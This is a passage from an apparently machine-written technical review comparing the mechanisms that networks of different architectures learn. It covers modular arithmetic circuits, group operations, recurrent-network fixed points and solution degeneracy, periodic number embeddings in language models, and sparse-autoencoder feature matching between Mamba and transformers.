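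The team also trained 703 one-layer networks of each architecture to compare their neurons' phases. A neuron with equal phases responds most strongly when $a$ and $b$ are equal, so the inputs that produce its strongest response show how close its phases are. The table compares the architectures' distributions of this closeness and of Zhong and colleagues' two measures. A value of zero means that two architectures have the same distribution. "Distance from equal phases" uses the centre of each neuron's activity instead of its peak.

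| Architectures compared | Position of peak | Distance from equal phases | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Adding MLP and constant attention | 0.097 | 0.773 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Adding MLP and learned attention | 0.124 | 0.752 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Side-by-side MLP and constant attention | 0.199 | 0.702 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
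| Side-by-side MLP and learned attention | 0.172 | 0.639 | 1.236 | 1.099 |
| The two MLPs | 0.289 | 0.915 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

The two transformers had very similar phases, which is strong evidence against a sharp division between a Clock architecture and a Pizza architecture. But they differed considerably in gradient symmetricity, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go too far in calling them close on every measure. Whether transformers resemble the adding MLP also depends on the measure. They are closer to the adding MLP than to the side-by-side MLP in the position of the peak, but slightly closer to the side-by-side MLP in their distance from equal phases.

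Some neurons in the transformers with learned attention had an additional wave in $a+b$, so attention had done a little of the Clock's multiplication before the MLP. The two kinds of transformer trained with different learning rates and penalties on large weights, so attention may not explain all the remaining differences between them.

### One mechanism or two

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that all four architectures use one mechanism, though they take different routes through the computation. Each network must map a pair of angles, which is a point on the torus, to their sum, which is a point on a circle. The disc is a projection of the torus, because adding the two angles' cosines gives one of the disc's coordinates and adding their sines gives the other.

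One can reply that the projection discards information. On the torus, $a$ and $b$ occupy separate dimensions, so an interchange intervention could replace $a$ and leave $b$ unchanged, whereas on the disc they share two dimensions. The projection maps (1, 3) and (3, 1) to the same point, and it maps all pairs of numbers that lie opposite each other on the circle to a single point.

The loss also affects the output. With equal phases, a simple neuron's input can be written as

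$$N(a,b) = 2\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\Big(\frac{w(a+b)}{2} + \phi\Big).$$

The first cosine shrinks towards zero as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite positions, so the whole group responds more weakly. He and colleagues found that each neuron's output weights also follow a wave, with twice the phase of its input wave. If the phases are evenly spread and the neurons have no other inputs, their contributions add up to the Pizza formula times a constant.

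When the phases are independent, the corresponding output wave has the phase $\phi_L + \phi_R$. Changing $a$ or $b$ then changes which neurons respond, but not how strongly the group responds. The neurons' contributions add up to the Clock formula, without the factor that depends on $a-b$. A plain MLP can thus produce the Clock's output scores without attention.

The measurements agree with this calculation. On both of Zhong and colleagues' measures, the adding MLPs were at the Pizza end and the side-by-side MLPs were at the Clock end. Transformers with learned attention were spread widely between them. The two formulas describe a real difference, but learned attention is not what separates them most clearly.

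The clearest difference comes from how the network receives its inputs. An MLP that starts by adding the embeddings applies the same weights to both numbers, so its phases have to be equal, which rules out the torus. An MLP that receives the embeddings side by side could also learn equal phases, but training usually led to other solutions.

Whether the disc and the torus count as one mechanism depends on how closely two computations have to match. They count as one if both only need to represent numbers as angles and combine several frequencies, but as two if each step has to preserve the same information and respond in the same way to interventions. The geometry alone also does not show how later layers use the disc, and networks that share the disc could use it differently.

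### Multiplication and permutations

Modular addition is the operation of a *cyclic group*, the simplest type of group. If the algorithm that networks learn for it reflects the structure of the task, networks trained on other groups should learn a corresponding algorithm.

Multiplication modulo a prime seemed to be an exception because earlier studies found that networks trained on it used all frequencies instead of a few. Nguyen (2026) showed in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that this finding came from looking at the numbers in their usual order.

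Multiplication modulo 7 shows why the order matters. The powers of 3, starting with $3^0$, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so multiplying two of these numbers amounts to adding their exponents. For example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7.

Nguyen trained a one-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 113, leaving out zero. With the numbers arranged by exponent, the embeddings had only four main frequencies, and 96.9% of the MLP neurons responded mainly to one frequency, compared with none in the usual order. The pattern held for ten primes, and for 113 it appeared in about 80% of runs with different starting weights. The evidence comes from patterns in weights and activity rather than interventions, so it supports a shared wave-based representation more firmly than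 a complete algorithm.

Permutations are a harder test because the order of the operations matters. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that networks represent each permutation as a matrix and multiply the matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the same kind of network on the same task. They trained 128 MLPs with one hidden layer to combine permutations of five objects and found that nearly all the neurons responded to cosets, which here are sets such as "all permutations that move object 1 to place 5".

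Suppose the network has to determine whether two successive permutations move object 1 to place 5. The first permutation moves the object to some intermediate place, and the second moves whatever is in one particular place to place 5. The object ends up in place 5 only if these two places are the same. A neuron can test this by assigning each place a different number and subtracting one place's number from the other's, since the result is zero only if the places match. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of object and final place, are more than enough to identify the combined permutation.

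A ReLU outputs zero for negative differences, so the network needs additional neurons to detect them. Stander and colleagues replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which detects differences of either sign. The networks then gave the correct answers with even higher confidence, although they had not been trained with this function. The coset account predicts this improvement. It also predicts their finding that accuracy fell to zero when they reversed the sign of one input's contribution but stayed perfect when they reversed both.

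In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both earlier accounts had captured part of the mechanism. The matrices permute a small set of vectors just as the permutations rearrange objects. For permutations of five objects, one such set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The researchers used this description to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of individual networks without testing every input. The bounds guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, whereas neither earlier account yielded useful bounds. The explanation remains incomplete for the other 55%, although a weak bound does not show that a network works differently.

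McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group learn exact or approximate cosets. They base this on results for cyclic groups and permutations, which they describe as the two extremes of group structure, and did not test the groups in between.

*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the task constrains the solution. It predicts, before training, which part of the embedding space a network will use. Functions on a group split into basic components called *irreducible representations*, much as a sound splits into frequencies. The paper uses the task's symmetry to work out which sets of these components could support a good solution. For permutations of five objects, this leaves two minimal candidates, each occupying 16 of the 120 dimensions.

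Networks normally took a median of 64,050 training steps to generalise, but only 150 when the researchers confined them to one of the predicted subspaces. Networks confined to a random subspace of the same size could not even fit their training data. The prediction also held for transformers with 2 to 12 layers and for twelve groups.

Across 20 unrestricted runs, the same one of the two candidate subspaces held a median of 90.5% of the embedding, measured by squared size. In eight of those runs it held only 33% to 57%, and the network still generalised fully. The starting weights could also change the outcome. The largest initial shift tested towards the other subspace, though still small, led the network to use that subspace in all five runs.

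These results show that the task can determine much of the representation before training begins, but they don't establish how the later layers use that representation. The networks usually learned the subspace that Stander and colleagues' coset circuit uses, but the matrix account also relies on such components. Predicting the representation also requires a task with a known group structure, which most tasks lack.

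## Variation among small recurrent networks

When a task has no known group structure, researchers have to measure how tightly it constrains what networks learn. Neuroscientists have done this with small recurrent networks, which they use as models of how a brain might remember, keep time or make decisions. They can train thousands of these networks and compare the variation between architectures with the variation between runs that differ only in random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other random choices in training.

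### Fixed points and a two-choice memory

Much of this work depends on finding a network's *fixed points*. A fixed point is a state $h^*$ that the network's update $F$ leaves unchanged while the input stays at some constant value $x^*$:

$$h^* = F(h^*, x^*).$$

Suppose a network has to remember which of two choices, left or right, it saw last. A single neuron can do this if it excites itself strongly enough:

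$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t).$$

Without input, this neuron has fixed points at 0.96, 0 and −0.96. If it starts at 0.5, it moves to 0.76, 0.91 and 0.95 and then settles at 0.96, which can stand for "right". An input pulse of −3 sends it to about −0.8, and it then settles at −0.96, or "left". It stays there until another strong pulse arrives. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) also describes two stable fixed points as the expected solution for memorising a binary value.

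The fixed point at 0 is unstable. Near a fixed point, each step multiplies a small deviation by the slope of the update, which here is $2(1-h^{*2})$. The slope is about a sixth at ±0.96, so deviations there shrink quickly. At 0 it is 2, so even a tiny deviation grows and moves the neuron towards one of the two choices.

In a larger network, a matrix $J$ of such slopes takes the place of the single number:

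$$h_t - h^* \approx J\,(h_{t-1} - h^*).$$

The eigenvalues of $J$ show the directions in which deviations shrink or grow. A point where some deviations shrink and others grow is a *saddle*, which can route the network towards one memory or another. A network can remember a continuous quantity by using a row of fixed points, called a *line attractor*. Researchers find these points by numerical search, and usually include states that change very slowly.

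### What stays the same across architectures

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues used fixed points to propose a compromise between universality and the influence of architecture. They compared simple recurrent networks, GRUs, LSTMs and a gated design called the UGRNN. They varied the activation function (ReLU or tanh), used three network sizes and applied four strengths of penalty on large weights, for a total of 96 configurations. They tuned the training settings for each configuration and trained it from 30 seeds, giving 2,880 networks per task.

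In the first task, three inputs occasionally send a pulse of +1 or −1, and the network must keep outputting the last pulse from each. In the second, it must produce a sine wave whose frequency depends on a constant input. In the third, it receives two noisy signals and a cue, and must output the running total of the signal that the cue selects.

The researchers first compared the geometry of the networks' activity by testing how well a linear transformation could align two networks' responses to the same inputs. On all three tasks, networks with the same architecture or activation function clustered together.

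The researchers then compared the arrangement of fixed points. In the first task, a representative network had eight stable fixed points at the corners of a cube, one for each combination of three bits, with saddles between them. To compare networks, they started each one 100 times near every fixed point and recorded which fixed point it reached next. This gave a graph of the possible transitions, which ignores where the points lie and how the network travels between them. These graphs were very similar across architectures. In the sine-wave task, the networks had one fixed point for each frequency, each in the middle of a loop of activity, and again the arrangement did not vary systematically with architecture.

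The third task fits the compromise less well. All the architectures formed approximate line attractors, but networks with the same activation function arranged their fixed points more similarly than networks with different ones. The gated networks also spread the running total over many slowly changing directions of activity, while the simple networks used only one.

The method may have made the networks look somewhat more alike than they were. Graphs can only be compared if they have the same number of points, so in the first task the researchers discarded networks whose graphs didn't have the most common number. These were less than 10% of the total, but they were also the most likely to have learned a different solution.

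### The effect of the activation function

A later study found a much larger role for architecture, although it changed only a small part of the design. In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, Tolmachev and Engel (2025) trained simple recurrent networks of 100 units whose activation function was ReLU, tanh or a sigmoid (an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1). They trained each kind with and without Dale's law, a biological rule that each unit either excites or inhibits all the units it connects to. They trained 100 networks for each of the six designs and mainly analysed the 50 best.

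Their main task resembles the cued task of Maheswaranathan and colleagues. The network receives evidence for "left" or "right" from two sources, called motion and colour, and must choose based on the source that a cue selects. In a second task, it must respond if an input is above 0.5, and in a third, it must reproduce a number after a delay.

On the main task, the tanh networks differed from the others in every respect the researchers measured:

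| Measure | ReLU and sigmoid networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Path of the activity | Stays near the origin until the evidence arrives | Separates by cue from the start |
| What single units respond to | A continuous range of preferences | One large group of similar units and a few outliers |
| Stable fixed points | Clusters for left and right, with the irrelevant source mostly suppressed | Sheets on which the irrelevant source remains visible |

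In the other two tasks, the three activation functions also produced separate clusters, and the tanh networks again differed most from the others. Dale's law had a smaller effect, and in the main task it barely changed the tanh networks.

To find out whether these differences reflect different mechanisms, Tolmachev and Engel fitted an eight-node network to the activity and output of each of the ten best networks per design. The small networks reproduced 71% to 92% of the variation in activity, depending on the design. In the ReLU and sigmoid networks, the cue inhibits the nodes that receive the irrelevant source. In the tanh networks, the cue pushes those nodes so far up the activation curve that further input hardly changes their activity.

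For example, suppose the cue adds −2 to an irrelevant ReLU node. An input of 1 then produces an activity of 0, but an input of 5 produces an activity of 3. Suppose instead that the cue adds +2 to an irrelevant tanh node. Its activity is 0.96 without input, and no input can raise it above 1. A second node, pushed to −0.96, cancels this constant activity at the output. The second node receives the relevant source, which can move it back onto the steep part of the tanh curve and so affect the decision.

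Networks using the two mechanisms should therefore respond differently to irrelevant inputs stronger than any in training. As predicted, the ReLU and sigmoid networks started to make mistakes in simulations, while the tanh networks did not.

Sigmoid networks did not use the same mechanism as tanh networks, even though the sigmoid also levels off at high inputs. One likely reason is that Tolmachev and Engel did not allow negative output weights. The activity of sigmoid units is never negative, so without negative weights they cannot cancel each other at the output as tanh units can. The effect of an activation function may therefore depend on other parts of the design.

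### Why the two studies disagree

The studies reach different conclusions mainly because they define a solution differently. Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared graphs of the transitions between fixed points, which stay the same if the points move but the network still passes between them in the same way. Tolmachev and Engel compared the positions of the fixed points, after rotating the sets to align them as closely as possible. They also computed the fixed points for 50 combinations of cue and evidence, whereas Maheswaranathan and colleagues set the changing inputs to zero. The positions under different inputs show how strongly the irrelevant source of evidence still affects the network, which the graph leaves out.

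The studies' findings also overlap more than their conclusions suggest. The 2019 study itself found that the arrangement of fixed points depends on the activation function in one task, the cued one. That study's other two tasks don't require the network to choose between a relevant and an irrelevant signal, so inhibition and saturation are less likely to produce different results on them.

Whether two networks share a solution then depends on what we want to predict. The transition graph is enough to predict which memories a network can hold and how it moves between them, but not how it responds to an unusually strong input.

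### Different solutions from the same settings

Both earlier studies looked for differences between designs, but Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, asked how much networks with the same design differ. Their simplest network has two neurons and four weights. It starts in the state (1, 0) and must be in the state (0, 1) at time 10.

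The researchers trained 10,000 such networks from random weights and found several kinds of solution. Some networks settle at a stable fixed point near the target. Others circle forever on a loop that passes close to it, or pass through the target at the right moment and then slowly decay to zero. All of them perform the task, and only the starting weights determine which kind a network becomes. Some of the solutions lie in separate regions of weight space, so gradual training cannot easily move a network from one to another.

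Larger networks also varied. In one task, the network receives a "Ready" pulse and then a "Set" pulse, and has to wait the same interval before producing a "Go" pulse. Some networks measure the two intervals with different patterns of activity, while others use one pattern for both. In networks of the second kind, "Ready" starts the activity on a path that leads to "Go", and "Set" moves it back to an earlier point on that path. If "Set" comes later than it ever did in training, these networks produce "Go" before "Set" arrives.

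Turner and colleagues summarised each network's behaviour, including its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, as a graph. Four graphs accounted for 93% of the 400 networks trained on this task. They attribute this variety to random starting weights, but the networks also ranged from 20 to 50 neurons, so size may have contributed. Network size is not a confound in the two-neuron experiment.

Some solutions appeared in simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs trained on the same task, while others depended heavily on the architecture. The most common solution among GRUs, for example, was rare or absent among the simple networks. The architecture therefore changed how often each solution occurred, but did not determine which one a particular network would learn.

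On a cued task like the one in the 2019 study, the researchers found only differences of degree. They suggest, but did not test, that the tasks in that study allow less variety because they require a meaningful output at every moment. The timing task requires one only at the end, so the network's activity before then is largely unconstrained.

### What raises and lowers the variation

Such variation among networks that perform a task equally well is called *solution degeneracy*. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured it in 3,400 simple recurrent networks, with 50 seeds for each condition. The tasks were to remember pulses, generate sine waves, compare two signals separated by a delay, and track a position from speed and direction.

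They measured degeneracy at three levels. For behaviour, they tested the networks on trials or delays twice as long as in training and calculated the standard deviation of the errors across seeds. For dynamics, they fitted a matrix $A$ to each network that predicts its next state from its recent states, and compared two networks by

$$d(A_1, A_2) = \min_{C}\,\lVert A_1 - C A_2 C^{-1} \rVert,$$

where $C$ can be any rotation or reflection. Two networks that go through the same motions in different directions of activity therefore have a distance of zero. For weights, they calculated the distance between the two matrices of recurrent weights after renumbering the neurons of one network to match the other as well as possible.

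They then varied four factors:

| Factor increased | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the task | falls | rises | falls |
| Feature learning | falls | rises | rises |
| Size of the network | falls | falls | falls |
| Penalties that simplify the weights | falls | falls | falls |

The researchers made tasks more complex by adding inputs and outputs, lengthening the delay or requiring an additional answer. Harder tasks leave fewer workable ways to process the input, so the networks' dynamics become more alike. They also require the weights to move further from their random starting values, which may be why the final weights differ more between networks.

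Feature learning is strong in the rich regime and weak in the lazy one. Rich networks tend to learn similar features, which makes their dynamics more alike. However, they varied more on longer trials, possibly because they overfitted the training trials, so similar dynamics in training do not guarantee similar behaviour elsewhere.

The result for size holds only if the amount of feature learning stays constant. With ordinary settings, widening a network also weakens its feature learning, which can increase the variation in dynamics. The last row covers two penalties, one that sets many weights to zero and one that reduces the recurrent weights to a few dominant patterns.

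The measure for weights probably overstates how much networks differ. Reversing the signs of a tanh neuron's bias and of all the weights into and out of it does not change the network's output. Renumbering neurons does not undo the sign reversal, so two networks that perform identical computations can be far apart on this measure.

All the main results come from one architecture. In a preliminary test with GRUs on the sine-wave task, added complexity again made the dynamics more alike and the weights less alike. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, an account for general readers, Huang and Rajan (2026) recommend larger networks, harder tasks or penalties to researchers looking for a common mechanism, and smaller or lazier networks to those studying individual differences.

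### Collapse onto one solution

On some tasks, trained networks vary very little. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained tanh networks on a cued running total, a three-bit memory and the memory of an angle, using four scales of starting weights and ten seeds for each scale. On each task, all the networks converged on essentially one solution. They formed line attractors for the running total, a cube of stable fixed points for the three-bit memory and a ring of fixed points for the angle. This simplicity bias concerns the dynamics that training produces, whereas the bias of untrained ReLU networks concerns the functions they compute.

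To find out whether other solutions exist, the researchers trained a second network with a penalty for resembling the first:

$$L' = L + \lambda\, S(R_2, R_1).$$

$L$ is the error on the task, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $S$ measures how well a linear function of the second network's activity $R_2$ predicts the first network's activity $R_1$. The researchers left out the activity that directly drives the output, since both networks must produce the same answers. They then trained a third network with penalties for resembling either of the first two.

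The penalised networks used oscillations instead of holding information at fixed points. In the three-bit memory task, the second network had no stable fixed points for any of the eight memories. In the angle task, the direction of activity that represented the angle rotated during the delay. The penalised networks usually did slightly worse than ordinary ones under training conditions, but some did better under strong noise. For example, the second network remembered angles more accurately when both the noise and the delay were large. These results come from individual penalised networks, so they show little about how much such alternatives vary between seeds.

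The alternatives have the same architecture as the ordinary networks, so the architecture can express them, but training normally fails to find them. *KPFlow* (Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Hazelden and colleagues trained 500 networks to remember positions on a circle, with starting weights ranging from nearly zero to large enough for chaotic activity. The networks typically ended up with a ring of fixed points. Training can change a network's activity only by changing its weights, and in a recurrent network this restricts the changes in activity to a few dimensions, about seven even with the largest starting weights. They conclude that this restriction comes from the structure of the network and not only from the task. GRUs had the same restriction, so it does not explain differences between recurrent designs.

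Another explanation is that training favours small weights. A follow-up, *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026), studied a linear network that has to reproduce a number after a delay. The network can hold the number in one persistent direction of activity, which requires only small weights, or pass it along a chain of neurons that amplifies it just in time for the answer. The chain needs larger weights but much less total activity. Gradient descent from small starting weights finds a solution close to the persistent one, while a strong penalty on activity produces networks that resemble the chain.

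Such chains also amplify noise, so a network that has to work under noise cannot reduce its activity as much. *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) likewise finds that noise inside a network can determine which of many otherwise equivalent solutions the network learns.

The collapse is consistent with the variety that Turner and colleagues found, because the two studies used different tasks. Qian and Pehlevan chose tasks for which the standard solution uses stable states, and they note that timing tasks already produce varied solutions without a penalty.

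### Testing an effect of architecture against chance

Since networks with the same design can differ this much, a difference between architectures is evidence of an effect only if it exceeds the spread between seeds.

One can test this by training many networks of each design on the same task and measuring the distance between every pair. Let $B$ be the average distance between networks of different designs, and $W$ the average distance between networks of the same design. The effect of architecture is then

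$$\Delta = B - W.$$

Suppose $B$ is 0.33. If $W$ is 0.32, changing the design adds almost nothing to the distance produced by changing the seed, but if $W$ is 0.05, most of the distance comes from the design. Someone who compared only one network of each kind couldn't measure $W$, so they could take 0.33 for a large difference in either case.

To test whether $\Delta$ could be due to chance, one can shuffle the labels "GRU" and "simple network" among the trained networks many times and recalculate it. The real value should be larger than nearly all the shuffled ones. The labels have to be shuffled across whole networks rather than single distances, because each network contributes to many distances. With three networks per design, there are only ten ways to divide them into two groups, so even a perfect separation would occur by chance one time in ten. With five per design, there are 126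 ways, which lowers that probability to below 1%.

Huang and colleagues estimated the measurement error in their distances between networks' dynamics by splitting a single network's recorded activity into two halves and measuring the distance between them. On the simplest version of the pulse-memory task, this distance was about 0.01. Distances between seeds were on average about ten times as large as such errors, so measurement error alone does not explain the variation between seeds.

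A clear separation between designs doesn't prove that the networks learned different mechanisms. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that trained and untrained ReLU networks could resemble each other more than trained ReLU networks resembled trained tanh networks. Their measure of geometry had detected a property of the activation function that existed before training. A comparison therefore needs untrained networks as controls. Tolmachev and Engel used these, along with trained networks whose connections they had shuffled. In both controls, the paths of activity already differed between activation functions, although training increased the difference. The fixed points were largely indistinguishable in the controls and separated clearly only in the intact trained networks, so they are better evidence that the activation function affects what a network learns.

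The spread between seeds also has to be measured under the same conditions as the difference between architectures. Harder tasks and richer training make the dynamics more alike across seeds, so a difference between architectures could be clear in the rich regime but hidden by the larger random differences in the lazy regime.

Average distances are less useful when networks fall into a few distinct types, as in the timing task. Researchers then have to count how often each type occurs in each design, which takes more runs. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several internal structures among networks with the same task and measure of error, and recommends many independent runs to separate robust features from accidents of a single run. If an architecture learns a particular solution in one run out of ten, the chance of never seeing it is 59%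 with five runs and about 0.5% with fifty.

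## Language models trained on text

Each of the small networks described so far learned a single task. A language model learns to predict text, which takes many skills, and models with different architectures often train on similar text. Training on similar text could lead them to learn the same mechanisms, which would reduce the effect of architecture.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as networks grow and train on more varied data, their representations converge on one statistical model of the world, regardless of architecture and even of whether the data are images or text. Their evidence comes from measuring whether two models treat the same inputs as similar. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of this agreement may come from chance correlations, citing a re-examination by Gröger and colleagues, *Revisiting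 the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that models still agree on which inputs resemble each other after a correction for chance, but that the agreement weakens a lot under stricter measures of distance.

Such measures compare whole collections of vectors, so two models can score as similar even if they differ in whether a particular piece of information is usable, as a study of numbers shows.

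### Periodic patterns in number embeddings

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, examined how language models represent the numbers 0 to 999. In the tokeniser they used, each of these numbers is a single token with its own embedding $E_n$. To find patterns that repeat along the number line, they used a Fourier transform, which gives the power of the embeddings at each frequency $\nu$:

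$$P(\nu) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\Big\lVert \sum_n E_n \cos(2\pi\nu n)\Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert \sum_n E_n \sin(2\pi\nu n)\Big\rVert^2\right),$$

where $N$ is 1,000 and the sums run over all the numbers $n$. At $\nu = 1/2$, which is a period of 2, the formula adds the embeddings of all even numbers and subtracts those of all odd numbers. The power is therefore high if even and odd numbers have different embeddings on average.

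All the models examined had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, including transformers, state space models and older word embeddings such as GloVe. Even a plain list of how often each number occurs in the training text has the same peaks, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

Earlier studies had taken such peaks as a sign that a model represents numbers by their remainders, as the small networks trained on modular addition do. Fu and colleagues tested this with a linear probe that predicts the remainder of $n$ after division by $T$ from the embedding $E_n$. They report its accuracy as Cohen's kappa,

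$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T},$$

which is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe. An LSTM had more power at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text. But the probe could read the last digit from the transformer with a kappa of 85, and from the LSTM it did no better than guessing.

### Why a clear peak can go with a failed probe

Suppose each embedding has only two coordinates. Within both the even numbers and the odd numbers, the first coordinate varies irregularly with a standard deviation of 10 and the second with a standard deviation of 0.1. We then add 1 to one of the coordinates for every even number and subtract 1 from the same coordinate for every odd number.

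If the shift is in the first coordinate, the power at period 2 is 1,000, about ten times the average at other frequencies. The peak is clear because the formula adds up the shift over a thousand numbers. A probe has to classify each number separately, and a shift of 1 is small compared with a spread of 10. If the values follow a bell curve, the best probe is right 54% of the time.

If the shift is in the second coordinate, the spectrum is the same, because the power is a sum over both coordinates. But the shift is now ten times the spread, so the probe makes almost no mistakes.

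A standard measure of how well a linear probe can separate classes is

$$\max_v \frac{v^\top S_B\, v}{v^\top S_W\, v}.$$

The matrix $S_B$ measures how far the class averages lie from the overall average, and $S_W$ measures how widely the members of each class scatter around their own average. The vector $v$ is a direction in the embedding space. In the example, this ratio is 0.01 when the shift is in the first coordinate and 100 when it is in the second. The power at period $T$ and its harmonics determines only the total size of $S_B$. Fu and colleagues proved that embeddings can have any amount of this power while no linear probe does noticeably better than chance. The LSTM came close to this extreme, with a ratio about a hundredth of the transformer's.

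### The same text, different architectures

Fu and colleagues trained several models on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages to find out what makes the remainders readable. The transformer, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 had almost 320 million weights each, and the LSTM had 232 million. The researchers used two optimisers, AdamW and the newer Muon. All the networks had similar peaks in their spectra. The table gives the kappa for the remainder after division by 10.

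| Network | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 72.1 | 85.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 69.7 | 77.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 80.1 | 76.7 |
| LSTM | about 0 | not tested |

The transformer ranked first when trained with Muon, but Mamba-2 ranked first with AdamW. Switching optimisers changed the transformer's result by 13 points, more than the gap between the best and worst of the three newer designs under Muon.

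Recurrence cannot explain the LSTM's failure, since Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recurrent too. Unlike them, the LSTM had no residual connections around its layers. When Fu and colleagues added these, the kappa rose to 39 for the last digit and to 85 for telling even numbers from odd. The scatter within classes also became less lopsided, with the ratio of its largest to its smallest variance falling from 8,569 to 1,048. The improved LSTM still did worse than the transformer on the last digit, perhaps partly because it was smaller. Residual connections made the largest difference here, though people rarely have them in mind when they contrast recurrent networks with transformers.

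### The same architecture, different text

Changing the training text had as large an effect as changing the architecture. Fu and colleagues retrained the transformer with Muon, each time removing a different kind of information about numbers from the text.

| Change to the training | Kappa for remainder after division by 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2 |
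| Context of 64 tokens instead of 1,024 | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers can interact | 53.0 |
| No numbers can interact | 45.0 |
| Context of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped with those of other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced at random | about 0 |

In the swapped version, the words stayed in place and the numbers came in realistic sequences, but the numbers were unrelated to the words around them. The fall from 85.4 to 28.8 means much of the structure comes from the contexts in which people use particular numbers. The random version kept only the overall frequency of each number. The spectral peaks survived every change, including that one, so number frequencies alone are enough to produce them.

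Some of the results reflect the limits of a linear probe. The unmodified transformer scored only 63.5 for remainders after division by 5, even though a number's last digit determines that remainder. The information was present, but grouping the ten digits into five classes made the classes harder for a linear probe to separate.

Remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfectly readable in eight fully trained models, both transformers and state space models, with 124 million to 671 billion weights. Remainders for 3 varied much more. Among the state space models, kappa was 99.4 for Mamba-2.8B and 48.5 for Falcon-Mamba-7B. For two transformers of the Llama family, it was 73.7 and 99.8. These models also differ in size and training data, and their scores do not group by architecture.

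The researchers examined what a model represents, but they did not intervene on the embeddings to test whether the model uses them. They also fine-tuned two of the transformers on addition, and the one trained on ordinary text learned faster than the one trained on random numbers. However, the second model had also missed everything else that text can teach about numbers, which may explain why it learned more slowly.

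### Training only on addition

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers on addition alone, starting from random weights. With numbers of up to nine digits, the tokeniser splits each number into groups of three, so the network has to compute each group of the answer modulo 1,000. For 700 + 600, for example, the last group is 300 and a 1 carries over. Both optimisers produced clear peaks, and the probes for 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect.

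The same architecture no longer learned readable remainders when every number and every sum had at most three digits and so fitted into a single token. Sums in this task do not wrap around. Training with Muon produced peaks at unrelated frequencies. With AdamW, the network generalised to new sums from one random seed but not the other. Two seeds per optimiser are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

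Two further tests support the idea that the format of the task matters. In six-digit addition, the structure that appeared with three-digit groups disappeared when the tokeniser gave most numbers their own token. In base 15, probes could read the remainders for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16 the probes failed altogether, although digits wrap around in that base too. Fu and colleagues suggest that they failed because 16, unlike 10 and 15, is not a product of smaller numbers that share no common factor.

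### Shared features in Mamba and transformers

Numbers are a small part of what a language model represents. To compare models more broadly, researchers need to divide each model's activity into meaningful parts, usually with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a separate network that learns to rebuild the model's activity from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a part of speech or a topic.

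Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used sparse autoencoders to compare Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. For each feature in Pythia, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it over a million tokens. These correlations averaged 0.74. For comparison, the average was 0.76 between Pythia and a copy trained from another seed, and 0.81 between two autoencoders trained on the same model.

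So most of the mismatch would have occurred without any change of architecture. The comparison may slightly favour Mamba, because it has twice as many layers and therefore twice as many candidates for each match. The best matches were mostly simple features, such as one that responds to a single word or punctuation mark. Complex features matched less well, both between architectures and between seeds.

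A study without such baselines can reach a much stronger conclusion from weaker evidence. Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, report that 99.98% of the features in Mamba-130M align with a feature in the smaller Pythia-70M. They scored the overlap between the tokens that activate each feature in a pair, from 0 to 1. The highest score was only 0.41, and they chose the threshold for "aligned", 0.35, after seeing the scores. Two unrelated features that were each active on 55% of tokens would score 0.38 by chance. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that their categories need a comparison with random pairs.

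The comparison method can also create apparent agreement between models. A *crosscoder* learns a single set of features for two models together, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that standard crosscoder training favors shared features. The paper proposes reserving some features for each model to represent differences between them.

### From features to circuits

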